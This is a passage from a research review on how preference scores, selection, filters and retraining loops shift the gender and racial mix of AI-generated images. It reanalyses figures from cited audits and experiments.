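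A smaller test used PixArt-α to make 100 images for each of three prompts, which asked for an unattractive face, a face and an attractive face. All three sets became more attractive over 50 steps. Across the 300 images, 61 faces changed from male to female and only 3 from female to male. Most faces stayed in the same age group, but nearly all of those that changed became younger.

The classifier labelled all these faces White before and after optimisation, so the test could not detect a loss of non-White faces. This result also shows why Abdel Magid and colleagues searched for starting noise instead of waiting for the generators to produce other groups.

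### Video generators before and after fine-tuning

Cai and colleagues compared each of two base video generators with a version fine-tuned on scores that reflect human preferences. They made ten videos for each prompt, covering the same 42 activities as their image tests. Three vision-language models labelled the person in 16 frames of each video.

To study gender, the researchers used prompts that named an ethnicity but no gender, such as "An East Asian person is baking cookies". Their gender scores can be converted into men's average share of the videos:

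- From ModelScope to InstructVideo, fine-tuned with HPS version 2.0, men's share rose from 74.1 to 76.5 percent. Chance could explain this difference (p = 0.11).
- From VideoCrafter-2 to T2V-Turbo, fine-tuned with HPS version 2.1 and two video-text models, it rose from 87.9 to 91.5 percent. Chance is an unlikely explanation here (p = 0.009).

Most of the gender imbalance existed before fine-tuning. It doesn't match the base models' video training data, in which men made up about 45 percent of people doing these activities. Cai and colleagues suggest it came from the image generators that the video models were built on.

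For ethnicity, the prompts mentioned only "a person". In the second pair, the measure of White overrepresentation fell from 0.69 to 0.64, which suggests a more balanced set, but the diversity index also fell, from 0.125 to 0.112. Cai and colleagues interpret this as a possible trade-off between reducing bias and preserving variety.

The way the paper calculated overrepresentation offers a simpler explanation. The measure is a group's share minus the share it would have if all groups were equally represented. The paper gives that equal share as one seventh, since it covers seven groups. But the published values for each generator add up to almost exactly zero, which is possible only if the equal share was based on only the groups that appeared.

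VideoCrafter-2 produced people from five groups, so an equal share was 20 percent. Black people no longer appeared in T2V-Turbo's output, which left four groups and raised the equal share to 25 percent. Adding the equal share back to each model's White overrepresentation score gives a White share of about 89 percent for both. White overrepresentation seemed to fall because the loss of a group had raised the equal share.

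Among the other groups, Middle Eastern people's share rose from about 5 to 10 percent, while East Asian people's fell from 5 to less than 1 percent. Black people disappeared from the videos after fine-tuning, but this could be chance, because they had made up only about 1 percent before, or roughly four videos out of 420. The fall in the diversity index could also easily be chance (p = 0.49).

### Fine-tuning one generator towards different scores

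The two pairs differ in generator and training method as well as score. Cai and colleagues' experiment allows a closer comparison because they fine-tuned the same faster version of VideoCrafter-2 towards three different scores. The table shows their gender results as shares, and their White shares corrected as just described.

| Score used for fine-tuning | Men's share | White share | Diversity index |
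|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 89% | 0.143 |
| HPS version 2.0 | 96% | 87% | 0.126 |
| HPS version 2.1 | 61% | 93% | 0.098 |
| PickScore | 69% | 88% | 0.147 |

Optimising images for HPS version 2.0 made the output more male, while optimising for HPS version 2.1 or PickScore brought it much closer to an even gender split. All three changes are too large to attribute to chance, but none of the changes in the diversity index is statistically significant. With HPS version 2.1, the published measure of White overrepresentation fell, but the corrected White share rose.

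Fine-tuning also made the people easier to label consistently. The ethnicity label was the same in all 16 frames for 57 percent of videos before fine-tuning and 83 percent after fine-tuning with HPS version 2.1. Clearer faces could therefore account for some of the small changes in ethnicity. They are unlikely to explain the large changes in gender, because the gender label was already the same in every frame for 88.5 percent of videos before fine-tuning.

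### Why the direction differs between scores

The changes in the table match the gender gaps that Cai and colleagues had found when the same scores rated still images. HPS version 2.0 strongly favoured men, while the other two slightly favoured women. To test whether a score's preference causes the change, the researchers trained two new reward models on the same 2.94 million pairs of images, each showing a man and a woman of the same ethnicity doing the same activity, along with some pairs that showed no faces. The labels always favoured the man for one model and the woman for the other.

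Fine-tuning with the first reward model raised men's share of the videos from 90 to 98 percent, while the second lowered it to 65 percent. The two training sets were meant to differ only in their labels, so these results are strong evidence that the preferences a reward model learns can determine which gender's share increases.

The size of a score gap is a less reliable guide to how much the images change. HPS version 2.1 rated images of women only 0.10 standard deviations higher than images of men, while the new model trained to prefer women rated them 0.74 higher. Yet optimising for HPS version 2.1 reduced the male share slightly more. One possible reason is that the gap is an average difference between finished images of men and women, whereas optimisation follows the gradient through any small changes that raise the score. Changes that make a face more attractive could gradually make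 it more feminine too. The strong link between HPS version 2.1 scores and attractiveness fits this explanation, but Cai and colleagues did not test it.

The prompt can also affect whether optimisation shifts images towards men or women. Optimising for ImageReward and CLIP scores turned many women into men when the prompt named an occupation, whereas optimising for HPS version 2.1 and PickScore scores made faces more feminine in portraits. In the matched-image tests, male faces scored higher for many jobs, including some held mostly by women, so naming an occupation may shift images towards men more than the prompt "a photo of a face" does.

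Fine-tuning with HPS version 2.1 alone made one generator's output less male, but the output of T2V-Turbo, a closely related generator, became more male after training that combined HPS version 2.1 with two video-text models. The video-text models may have outweighed HPS version 2.1, although other differences in training could have contributed.

Even a reward designed to increase variety can reduce gender balance. *Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) tests such rewards on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, which started with a nearly perfect gender-balance score of 0.986. Fine-tuning with a reward based on counts lowered the score to 0.746. The paper's own method, which uses a different reward, lowered it only to 0.935.

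### The missing test of best-of-N

No published study appears to have counted perceived groups before and after plain best-of-N selection from a text-to-image generator. Abdel Magid and colleagues conclude that best-of-N with these reward models would skew the demographics of the selected images, but this is a prediction based on evidence from noise optimisation and matched images.

Studies of best-of-N usually measure whether the chosen image follows the prompt. Rawal and colleagues used three such benchmarks, and Bucciarelli and colleagues report results on one of them. *Visual Autoregressive Models Beat Diffusion Models on Inference Time Scaling* (2025) selects the best of 195 images and checks properties such as colour, shape, texture and the number of objects. It warns that a search can exploit a scoring model's biases, for example by choosing a beautiful image that omits details from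 the prompt. The same problem could affect which people appear in the selected images, but these benchmarks would not reveal it.

*Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps* (2025) uses the LAION aesthetics predictor, CLIP score and ImageReward to search among candidate images. These criteria overlap with those in the optimisation experiments. Researchers who run such searches could label the people in the candidates and in the chosen images with little extra work.

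The closest evidence from generated images comes from Maluleke and colleagues, who found that a larger fraction of White faces than of Black faces ranked in the top quarter. But human raters ranked those images, which came from three face generators. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) counts groups before and after selection by CLIP score, but it uses real images from the web. Its filter removed images labelled Asian most often, followed by White, Latino and Black. Noise optimisation with CLIP, by contrast, turned many non-White faces White. Optimisation may therefore reduce the representation of different groups than selection does, even when both use CLIP.

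Optimisation can also raise scores much further than choosing from a few samples. In the "unattractive face" test by Mannering and colleagues, PixArt-α's images had an average HPS score of 0.284 before optimisation, with a standard deviation of 0.009. Optimisation raised the average to 0.348, a gain of about seven standard deviations. If scores follow a normal distribution, only about one image in a trillion would score that high without optimisation. Under the same assumption, the best of four images is on average about one standard deviation above the mean, and the best of 195 about 2.7.

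The effect of best-of-4 on attractiveness can be estimated in the same way. Mannering and colleagues generated faces with five generators and found correlations of 0.10 to 0.29 between attractiveness and HPS version 2.1 scores. If both are normally distributed, best-of-4 would raise average attractiveness by about 0.1 to 0.3 standard deviations. Noise optimisation raised it by about five standard deviations for PixArt-α. The optimisation results therefore plausibly show the direction of best-of-N's effect with the same score and prompt, but the change in attractiveness from choosing among four images would be much smaller.

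The effect on a group's share could still be large, because strict best-of-N selection can nearly eliminate a group whose images consistently score even slightly lower. The loss depends on how much the groups' scores overlap among images from one generator and one prompt, and the optimisation experiments do not measure this overlap.

Mannering and colleagues examined the documentation for the 18 open-weight image generators on LMArena's leaderboard in August 2026. Developers had fine-tuned at least 10 of them towards human preferences and had not done so for 3, while the documentation for the other 5 was unclear. Candidate images from the fine-tuned generators may therefore already reflect these preferences before anyone selects among them. If this optimisation has reduced a group's share of the images, selecting with a similar score could reduce it again.

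## Audits of filters and generators in use

Developers use scores to choose training images as well as generated ones. Two large audits examined filters that select web images this way before any generator trains on them, so the filters changed groups' shares of the training data. Neither audit measured what happens to generated images.

### The LAION aesthetics predictor

LAION, a non-profit that publishes open datasets, used its aesthetics predictor to score images with English captions in LAION-5B, a collection of more than five billion web images. It kept the roughly 1.2 billion that scored at least 4.5, and Stability AI trained the earliest versions of Stable Diffusion on them. A stricter subset, popular for fine-tuning generators, requires a score of at least 6.5 and contains about 625,000 images, or roughly one in 1,900 of those 1.2 billion.

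Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, searched the captions for words that name groups of people. They calculated each word's pointwise mutual information with the strict subset. This is the logarithm of the ratio of the word's actual frequency there to its expected frequency if captions and scores were unrelated. A negative value means the 6.5 cut-off removed images with that word more often than average.

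"Woman" and "women" had the highest value of all the terms. Captions that mentioned men, LGBTQ+ people, Jews or Muslims were less likely to pass the cut-off, while those that mentioned Hindus, Buddhists or Christians were more likely to pass. In the strict subset, 15,706 captions mentioned women, 102 contained "gay", 20 "lesbian", 9 "transgender" and none "non-binary". Some of these counts are low mainly because few captions use the words at all.

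The terms "white" and "Latino" show why both measures matter. Both had a value of −0.95, meaning they appeared 40 to 50 percent as often as expected, depending on the base of the logarithm. Yet 9,617 captions contained "white" and only 26 contained "Latino" or a variant. In many of the 9,617, "white" may not refer to people. *Who's in and who's out?* found in a manual check of web captions that "white" and "black" mostly described clothing, and dropped both words.

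Taylor and colleagues looked for an explanation in the predictor's history. LAION's founder built the predictor alone and based key design choices on his own taste. About 60 percent of its training images came from an English-language photography contest site, whose members scored them. Another 34 percent were generated images rated by AI enthusiasts, and the 50 most active volunteers supplied 87.4 percent of those ratings. Taylor and colleagues connect the preference for images of women to a long tradition of Western art made to please heterosexual men. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by retraining the predictor on other people's ratings.

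Another possible explanation is the mix of websites. Sites where photographers and artists show their work were more prominent in the strict subset, and these sites may post more portraits of women. However, this predictor's scores also changed when Mannering and colleagues edited single faces, which suggests that the face itself affects the score. The audit also began with images that had passed the 4.5 cut-off, so it missed any losses below that score.

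### CLIP filtering on CommonPool

CommonPool is a public collection of 12.8 billion captioned web images that researchers use to compare filters. One standard filter keeps the 30 percent of image-caption pairs with the highest CLIP scores. *Who's in and who's out?* applied this filter to a sample of 12.8 million pairs and kept 3.84 million.

The researchers then ran 100,000 of the images through Rekognition, Amazon's face-analysis software, which found exactly one face in each of about 11,000. By its labels, male faces outnumbered female ones by 42.1 percent before filtering and 63.9 percent afterwards. The female share fell from about 41 to 38 percent because the filter kept female faces at 0.87 times the rate for male ones. As a check, they compared the faces with photographs of people who had reported their own gender. By this method, the filter kept 608 of 2,444 female faces (24.9 percent)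 and 847 of 3,070 male ones (27.6 percent), a gap of about 2.3 standard errors.

*Who's in and who's out?* calls this pattern exclusion amplification: a filter removes an already underrepresented group at a higher rate. Age followed a similar pattern. Among the youngest faces, female faces were more common than male ones and more likely to pass the filter, while older women were rarer than older men and less likely to pass.

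Race fit the pattern less well. Images labelled White made up 66.8 percent of the faces before filtering, but images labelled Black passed the filter at the highest rate. The filter kept 35 percent of images labelled as Black men and 29 percent of those labelled as Black women.

The filter changed the mix of languages much more. Pairs with English captions made up 35.5 percent of the sample. Of these, 48 percent passed, compared with about 20 percent of pairs with captions in other languages, so the English share rose to about 57 percent. Captions with LGBTQ+ terms also passed much less often than captions with other identity terms.

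CLIP learned from English captions, which probably explains much of the language gap. The researchers also suspect that CLIP favours data resembling its training set, but OpenAI has not released that set. Some websites may have better captions than others, so the audit does not show that changing only the person in an image would change the outcome. CommonPool's creators had already removed images and captions flagged as sexual or toxic, and the audit does not count those losses.

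The aesthetics filter appears to favour women and the CLIP filter men, but the first finding comes from searching captions and the second from labelling faces. In the CLIP audit, female faces passed less often than male ones, yet 61 percent of pairs whose captions contained "woman" or "women" passed, twice the overall rate. Comparing the filters fairly would require the same images and labels.

### Applying the same scores to generated images

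Researchers also use both scores to judge generated images. Taylor and colleagues cite a study that measured a generator's output quality by the percentage of images scoring above 6.5 on the aesthetics predictor. Keeping only those images would apply the same cut-off as the strict LAION subset. A developer who used the same score to choose training images and then outputs could reduce a group's share of the training data and then its share of the selected outputs.

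Selection rates measured on web images do not apply directly to pools of generated images. Web images differ in caption and source site, whereas the candidates in a pool usually share one prompt and one generator. This removes some causes of a score gap, such as the language of the caption, but scores can still differ because of the face itself, as they did in controlled tests.

### Safety filters after generation

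Safety filters act on finished images, so they are closer to the selection step. *OVERT* (2025), a test of wrongful refusals by image generators, reports that Stable Diffusion relies only on such a filter, while Google's Imagen 3 filters both prompts and images. Stable Diffusion's filter compares each image's CLIP embedding with the embeddings of 17 unwanted concepts. If the image is close enough to any of them, the program returns a black square.

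Only one study appears to have counted, by gender, the generated images that this checker blocks. *Uncurated Image-Text Datasets* (2023) used 4,614 captions of real photographs as prompts for Stable Diffusion 1.4, and the checker flagged 36 of the generated images. Captions of photographs labelled as showing women made up 35.04 percent of the prompts but produced 51.61 percent of the flagged images. The study could not determine whether the generator made more sexual images from those captions or the checker was more likely to flag images of women.

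Those two percentages may not be comparable. The 35.04 percent is a share of all 4,614 photographs, including those not labelled as showing only men or only women. The 51.61 percent matches 16 out of 31 but no fraction of 36, so it probably leaves out five flagged images that lacked such a label. Among all photographs with one of these labels, women's share was about 45 percent. At that rate, a random draw of 31 would include 16 or more photographs of women about three times in ten.

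In *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering*, Leu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024) ran a larger test on real photographs. They applied three classifiers for sexual or otherwise inappropriate content to two collections that they treated as free of it, so every flag counted as a false alarm. The table shows how often each classifier flagged photographs of women and of men.

| Classifier | Web photographs, women and men | Everyday scenes, women and men |
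|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion's safety checker | 5.5% and 4.1% | 1.2% and 1.2% |
| LAION's CLIP-based classifier | 18.5% and 0.7% | 5.1% and 0.8% |
| NSFW-CNN | 1.2% and 0.2% | 0.8% and 0.2% |

All three classifiers flagged web photographs of women more often than those of men, but the effect on women's share of a pool depends on how many images the filter removes. If half of the images in a pool showed women, filtering at these rates would reduce their share to 49.6 percent with Stable Diffusion's checker and to about 45 percent with LAION's classifier. NSFW-CNN flagged photographs of women about six times as often as those of men, but it would barely change the shares because it flagged so few images.

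All three also flagged people with lighter skin more often than people with darker skin. On web photographs, Stable Diffusion's checker flagged 5.2 percent of people with lighter skin and 1.6 percent of people with darker skin. The checker also flagged 9.1 percent of photographs of children, compared with 4.0 percent for adults aged 30 to 64. Leu and colleagues used heat maps to see which parts of an image influenced each decision. LAION's classifier relied mainly on women's faces, even in a picture that also showed a man with much more exposed skin. Women's faces had less influence on Stable Diffusion's checker, which also flagged sausages and doughnuts.

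These false-alarm rates could understate the losses among generated images if a generator draws one group with less clothing. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026) noted that Stable Diffusion often exposed women's skin and examined this pattern by running a detector over all its images.

Evidence on smaller groups is mostly anecdotal. *Stereotypes and Smut* (2023) tested image generators with prompts for people of various gender identities. Stable Diffusion sometimes returned black squares, and DALL-E 2 refused some prompts containing "trans" or "transgender" but accepted the same sentence with "man" or "woman" instead. The paper concludes that such blocks probably contribute to the erasure of these groups, but it does not report how often they occurred, so the change in each group's share of images cannot be calculated.

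### When a service returns no image

Outsiders often cannot tell whether a commercial service blocked a prompt or a finished image. In tests for *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models* (2026), one error code covered both cases. Google's Nano Banana generator returned a code for an unknown error, which did not confirm that a filter was responsible.

Refusals can be common for pictures of people. In *CuRe* (2025), a study of how generators depict different cultures, DALL-E 3 returned an image for only 33.5 percent of requests in the "People" category, compared with at least 78.5 percent in every other category. Refusal rates can also vary by country. *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (2026) reports that DALL-E 3 refused 72 percent of political prompts in the Chinese-language set for China, but less than 17 percent in the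 sets for English-speaking countries. Each of these refusals persisted through up to 25 attempts. A filter that causes such refusals can remove a group without comparing any images of people.

Audits that leave out refused requests can mislead. Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026) showed this with text models in *Refusal Is Not Scored*. One model refused prompts about North Koreans about twice as often as prompts about Americans, and auditors who followed the common practice of discarding refusals would have missed that difference.

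Bias scores for image generators can be hard to compare when some generators return no image for many prompts. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) scored how stereotypical four generators' images were on a scale from 0 to 5. Nano Banana 2 had the lowest average, 3.16, and GPT Image 2 the highest, 3.49. But Nano Banana 2 returned no image for 21.2 percent of requests, mostly in the race, religion and profession categories, compared with 0.3 percent for GPT Image 2. The two averages therefore cover different sets of prompts, and Nano Banana 2's rank might have been different if it had returned images for all of them.

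### Gender across versions of Stable Diffusion

Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, compared four versions of Stable Diffusion on 20 occupations. They generated 2,000 images from each version, using five wordings per occupation and 20 seeds per wording, and labelled the people with DeepFace. The last column of the table compares women's share of the images with their share of the same jobs in US labour statistics, averaged over the occupations.

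| Version | Labelled male | Labelled White | Women's share compared with the workforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 77.0% | 56.7% | 27.1 points lower |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 77.3% | 57.1% | 27.6 points lower |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 81.0% | 60.7% | 31.2 points lower |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 70.1% | 62.0% | 20.4 points lower |

On average, women hold about half of the jobs in these 20 occupations, so comparing the images with equal shares instead of actual employment gives almost the same overall gap. The two comparisons can differ more for individual jobs. Women make up 82 percent of US social workers but only 22 percent of the social workers drawn by Stable Diffusion 2.1. Stable Diffusion 3 Medium was the most balanced version on gender overall, yet 98 percent of the pilots it drew were male.

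The gender gaps are far too large for DeepFace's errors to explain. The small rise in the White share is less certain, because DeepFace mislabelled the race of about one in eight generated faces in the earlier test of classifiers. All four versions ran at a guidance scale of 7.5 and produced images 512 pixels wide, although Stability AI designed the two newer ones for 1,024. Some differences between versions may therefore come from the settings.

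Gupta and Brown also generated 100 images with OpenAI's GPT-image-1, 20 for each of five occupations. They report that 68.5 percent showed men, compared with 84.5 percent for Stable Diffusion on the same occupations. The 68.5 percent figure must contain an error, since any share of 100 images is a whole percentage. More seriously, Gupta and Brown chose the five occupations for which Stable Diffusion's images had been most stereotyped. Almost any other generator would look better on such a list, so the comparison is weak evidence that GPT-image-1 is fairer.

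### Race compared with census data

Mucher, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*, tested three models with 150 prompts that do not mention race. Fifty prompts named an occupation, 50 a place (as in "A person from Baltimore") and 50 a surname, all with racial shares known from US census data. The researchers generated 100 images per prompt with each model and used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to label each person's race.

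They measured the gap for each prompt by total variation distance:

distance = ½ × the sum, over all racial categories, of |share in the images − share in the census|

A distance of 0.3 means that 30 percent of the images would have to show someone of a different race to match the census. The average distance was 0.310 for Flux Schnell, 0.312 for Imagen 4 Fast and 0.452 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo. Chance accounts for only a small part of these distances. If the census shares were 60, 19, 13, 6 and 2 percent, a generator that matched them exactly would still have an average distance of about 0.06 in samples of 100 images.

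Models with similar distances can differ in which groups they overrepresent or underrepresent. All three models tended to underrepresent Black people, but Imagen 4 Fast did so most, with only 172 of 15,000 images labelled Black. Its share of images labelled Black was below the census figure on every prompt where that figure was above 5 percent. Flux Schnell and Imagen 4 Fast overrepresented White people, while Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo underrepresented them and often produced Asian people instead. Gupta and Brown, by contrast, found a White majority for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, but their model, prompts and classifier were all different.

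The labels are least reliable for Hispanic people. Agreement between Gemini and two human reviewers was 0.463 for that category, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Gemini often chose "Hispanic" for people the reviewers saw as White, so the true overrepresentation of White people may be larger than reported. Mucher and colleagues use the census only as a reference distribution and leave the choice of target to whoever uses the audit.

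### When a group is missing from the pool

Some generators rarely draw a group even when the prompt asks for it. Dai and colleagues tested Qwen-Image, an open generator, on scenes where it tended to follow a stereotype. When all three of its images for a neutral prompt matched the stereotype, requests for the stereotyped person succeeded 97 percent of the time and requests for the opposite only 54 percent. Every image they sampled for "A woman mover helping with relocation" showed a man, so selecting among those images could not have yielded a woman. These success rates do not describe ordinary prompts, because Dai and colleagues kept only the 1,831 of 4,705 scenes that showed a stereotyped default.

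### Why final outputs do not reveal the cause

Each stage of a system multiplies a group's odds, as the selection formula does. Using odds throughout, the result is:

final odds = training odds × change in the generator × change from prompt rewriting × change from guidance × change from selection

An audit of finished images measures only the final odds. Suppose 20 percent of the engineers in a service's delivered images are women, or odds of 1 to 4. The training data may have contained 20 percent women, with no change at any later stage. Or the data may have been balanced, with guidance halving women's odds and a filter halving them again. The delivered images would look the same to an auditor in both cases, but new training data would address the first problem, while weaker guidance and a different filter would address the second.

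Comparing versions does not solve this, because developers usually change the data, the design and the training method together. Open weights help more, because an auditor using Stable Diffusion 1.5 can write the exact prompt, vary the guidance scale, switch off the safety checker and save every candidate. The weights still do not reveal the training data. Stability AI disclosed that early versions used LAION's datasets, but it describes the data for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large only in general terms.

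To audit a closed service, an auditor would need the final wording of each prompt, even when the request is refused. DALL-E 3 returns its rewritten prompt only when it also returns an image. The company would also need to disclose its guidance settings, how many candidates it generates for each image it delivers, and the criterion and cut-off for choosing among them. Separate error codes for blocked prompts and blocked images would show where requests fail.

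The most useful disclosure would be the number of images from each perceived group before and after every filter, counted with the same classifier. A company could publish these counts without releasing any rejected images, and auditors could use them to calculate the effect of selection even if the training data stayed secret.

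## Retraining on selected images

People post the generated images they keep, and developers collect images from the web to train new generators. When developers train on these selected images, a group's share of them in one round becomes its share of the training images in the next. Users of the new generator then select again, so a small loss in one round can grow over several.

### From chosen images to a new generator

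JourneyDB, a collection of Midjourney pictures that users chose to enlarge, is a real example of the first half of this loop. A generator trained on it would learn what users liked, even though its developer never built a reward model or saw the rejected pictures. Ferbach and colleagues therefore describe such training as a hidden form of preference optimisation.

Automatic scores can also be used to select generated images for retraining. *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD* (Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez et al., 2024) shows that LAION-5B already contains images from StyleGAN, DALL-E and other generators. The aesthetics predictor helped select the LAION images used to train Stable Diffusion.

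In the mathematical version of the loop, the current generator makes K images, a user picks one by the softmax rule described earlier, and the next generator trains on many such picks. If it learns them perfectly, then:

p_next(x) = p(x) × H(x)

Here p(x) is the probability that the current generator produces image x. H(x) is K times the chance that a user picks x from a set of K images, averaged over the other images that might be in the set. Images with H above 1 become more common, and those with H below 1 become rarer. When K is very large, H(x) is proportional to exp(r(x)), which gives the reward-tilted distribution described earlier.

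Repeating the large-K rule t times multiplies each image's original probability by exp(t × r(x)), apart from a constant factor. Five rounds of mild selection therefore have the same effect as one round with scores five times as large. Suppose again that a group makes up 10 percent of the images and that each of its images scores exactly 0.5 lower than every other image.

| Rounds of selection and retraining | Group's share, choosing from 4 images | Group's share, choosing from very many |
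|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 7.0% | 6.3% |
| 2 | 4.8% | 3.9% |
| 3 | 3.3% | 2.4% |
| 5 | 1.5% | 0.9% |

Small grids slow the loss but do not stop it. As the group becomes rarer, more grids contain none of its images, so users have fewer chances to choose one.

### Why the average score keeps rising

Ferbach and colleagues prove that each round raises the average of exp(r) by at least

((K − 1) / K) × variance of exp(r) / exp(r_max)

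where r_max is the highest score the generator can reach. The more the scores differ, the more selection has to work with. If all images score the same, the variance is zero and selection changes nothing. The loop can therefore settle only when every image that the generator still produces has the same score.

The average score is a poor guide to how much a small group is losing. In the last column of the table, the average of exp(r) rises by only about 0.2 percent between the fourth and fifth rounds, while the group loses 39 percent of its remaining share. A developer who watched the average might conclude that the process had nearly finished.

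In the long run, the generator produces only the highest-scoring images it could make at the start, in their original proportions to one another. The proof assumes that the first generator had a nonzero probability of making these images. A group can survive only if some of its images reach the top score. In the earlier example, the group starts at 10 percent of images, and 2 percent of its images reach the top score, compared with 4 percent of other images. Its share settles at 5.3 percent, the same limit as under strict best-of-N.

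These results assume that the score never changes, that each generator learns its training distribution without error, and that it trains only on the most recently selected images. Real training breaks all of these assumptions to some degree, so experiments are needed as well.

### Selecting by a classifier's confidence

Ferbach and colleagues ran the loop on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs in ten classes of equal size, such as airplanes, cats and ships. In each round, their generator made 50,000 images, and a simulated user kept 2,500 of them using scores from a classifier that was correct on 92 percent of test photographs.

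In one run, each image's score was five times the classifier's probability that it showed an airplane. Over ten rounds, airplanes came to dominate the output, as expected, because the score explicitly rewarded them.

In another run, the score was the classifier's confidence in its best guess, multiplied by 15. Representation of the classes became steadily more unequal, because the classifier tends to be more confident about some classes than others. This happened even though the score doesn't depend on which class the classifier guesses and resembles a quality filter that keeps clear, recognisable pictures. The multiplier makes the selection fairly strong, so an image with 99 percent confidence is about 4.5 times as likely to be picked as one with 89 percent.

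During this run, a standard measure of how realistic individual images looked improved, but FID became much worse. Ferbach and colleagues attribute most of that worsening to the unequal classes. A developer who checked only the realism of individual images would have missed the problem.

Three repeats of the confidence run gave similar curves. Random drift is therefore an unlikely cause of the imbalance, because it should have favoured different classes in different repeats. However, retraining can introduce errors of its own that favour the same classes every time. None of the published CIFAR-10 runs kept images at random for comparison, so the experiment does not show how much of the imbalance came from selection.

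### From object classes to groups of people

The CIFAR-10 result shows that selecting images by a score can unbalance classes even when the score isn't based on class. The same could happen with groups of people, since tests of reward models found that scores differed by perceived race and gender even when the prompt specified neither. The experiment doesn't show which group would lose representation or how quickly, because that depends on the scoring model, the generator and the prompts.

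The CIFAR-10 runs also selected from a pool that included both airplanes and cats, whereas a Midjourney user usually chooses among four pictures of the same thing. Such choices can change who appears in pictures of doctors, but the balance between subjects, such as doctors and nurses, depends on which prompts people write and how often they enlarge any of the results.

A direct test would retrain a text-to-image generator for several rounds on its own images, selected by a widely used reward model, and count the people in each perceived group after every round. It would compare these counts with those from a second loop that kept images at random. No published experiment appears to have done this. The image experiments that do count groups of people mostly retrain without selecting by score, so they are best read as evidence about the second loop.

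### Groups can lose share without any selection

He, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, trained a generator on chest X-rays and then trained each later generation only on the previous one's output. Men appeared in 53 percent of the original X-rays and 70 percent of the images in generation 4. The range of ages narrowed towards middle age, and less common conditions such as pneumonia became rarer.

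The odds that a generated image showed a woman roughly halved in four rounds. In the large-K formula, a constant score gap of about 0.18 per round would have the same effect. Retraining errors can therefore reduce women's representation as much as a mild selection bias does, and researchers who retrain on selected images without a control could mistakenly attribute both effects to selection.

Image quality fell sharply over the same period, as FID rose from 22.9 in the first generation to 115.9 in the fourth. The patient's sex would have been harder to identify in blurrier X-rays, so the later figures are less certain than the early ones.

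Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024), in *Fairness Feedback Loops*, found that results can vary greatly between datasets. They trained chains of generators on CelebA and FairFace, with each generator learning from the previous one's output. Classifiers trained on the original photographs labelled 1,000 images from each generation. On CelebA, the smaller of the two gender groups eventually fell to 0 percent. On FairFace, which has a more balanced mix of people, the images deteriorated badly but the groups stayed balanced.

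The zero should be interpreted with some caution. Wyllie and colleagues judge that the generated faces stopped being useful for training classifiers somewhere between the first and fifth generations. A classifier may assign nearly every badly distorted face to one group, and its labels would then be weak evidence of what a viewer would see. In their coloured-digit experiments, one chain drifted towards images resembling an 8 and another towards a 3, and that shape determined which class of digits dominated. The balance between the colour groups changed little in the chain that drifted towards an 8.

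### Repeated truncation and guidance

Alemohammad and colleagues first explain the loss of variety with a simple model. They fit a normal distribution to a finite sample, draw a new sample from it, and repeat. The mean drifts at random, and they prove that the variance eventually shrinks to zero, even when the sampling doesn't favour typical values. Larger samples slow the process.

The researchers then added the sampling bias that developers often use to get cleaner images. They used truncation at 0.7 for StyleGAN2 and stronger guidance for a diffusion model of handwritten digits. Without this bias, both the quality and the variety of images had declined with each generation of models. Adding it maintained or improved quality but made variety decline faster.

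The experiment measured variety by how much of the range of real images the generator still covered, but did not count how many people from each demographic group appeared. Its StyleGAN2 chain started from FFHQ, the same face dataset on which Maluleke and colleagues found that one round of stronger truncation removed the faces labelled Black. Repeated truncation would plausibly remove them too.

Even mild truncation could greatly reduce a minority's share over repeated rounds of retraining. In the earlier example, viewers perceive a face as belonging to a 4 percent minority when one normally distributed feature exceeds a threshold. Truncation at 0.9 lowers the minority's share to 2.6 percent. If each new generator learns the truncated distribution perfectly and the developer truncates again at 0.9, the share falls to about 0.15 percent after five rounds.

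### Filling quotas during training

Wyllie and colleagues also tested a correction called STAR, short for stratified algorithmic reparation. In most of their tests, STAR collects 125 candidate images for every 100 places in a training batch. Classifiers label the candidates, and STAR tries to fill equal quotas for every combination of group and class label. If it runs out of images for one quota, it fills the remaining places at random from the leftover candidates.

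Applying STAR to the generators preserved more balance on all four datasets than applying it only to the classifiers trained on their output. On CelebA, it kept more of the smaller group than no intervention did, but it could not reach equal shares. On FairFace, it could not get enough images for the smallest combinations of race, age and gender, partly because the generator rarely produced them and partly because the classifiers used for labelling were biased.

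The size of the candidate pool explains part of this limit. If a group makes up 10 percent of the candidates, about 12 or 13 of 125 candidates belong to it. Even if all of them enter the batch, the group's share rises only to 12.5 percent. One round of STAR can therefore raise a share by at most a quarter. If the group's share in the next generator's output is more than a fifth lower than in the training batch, it still ends up below where it started.

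Quotas also force the program to reuse a rare group's images more heavily, which gives more weight to any labelling mistakes or visual defects in them. *Fairness Feedback Loops* warns that this could speed up the deterioration of the images that the quotas are meant to protect.

### Mixing in real data

The most widely tested remedy is to include original data in every round. In another CIFAR-10 run, Ferbach and colleagues kept the same confidence score but used real photographs for two thirds of the training data. The ten classes stayed roughly equal, while the average score rose and then levelled off.

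Adding real data to the training set limits the group's loss of share but does not cancel the bias. In the 10 percent example with very large K, suppose half of each training set is original data, in which the group still makes up 10 percent. The group's share falls to 8.2 percent after one round and settles at about 7.3 percent. Without original data, it falls to 0.9 percent after five rounds and is still falling. Ferbach and colleagues prove more generally that the average score stays above its starting value even with real data included, so the output doesn't return to the original distribution.

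They also prove a bound on how far the generator can drift. Let m be the number of selected images for each original image in the training set. If m is less than 1/(K − 1), then in every round

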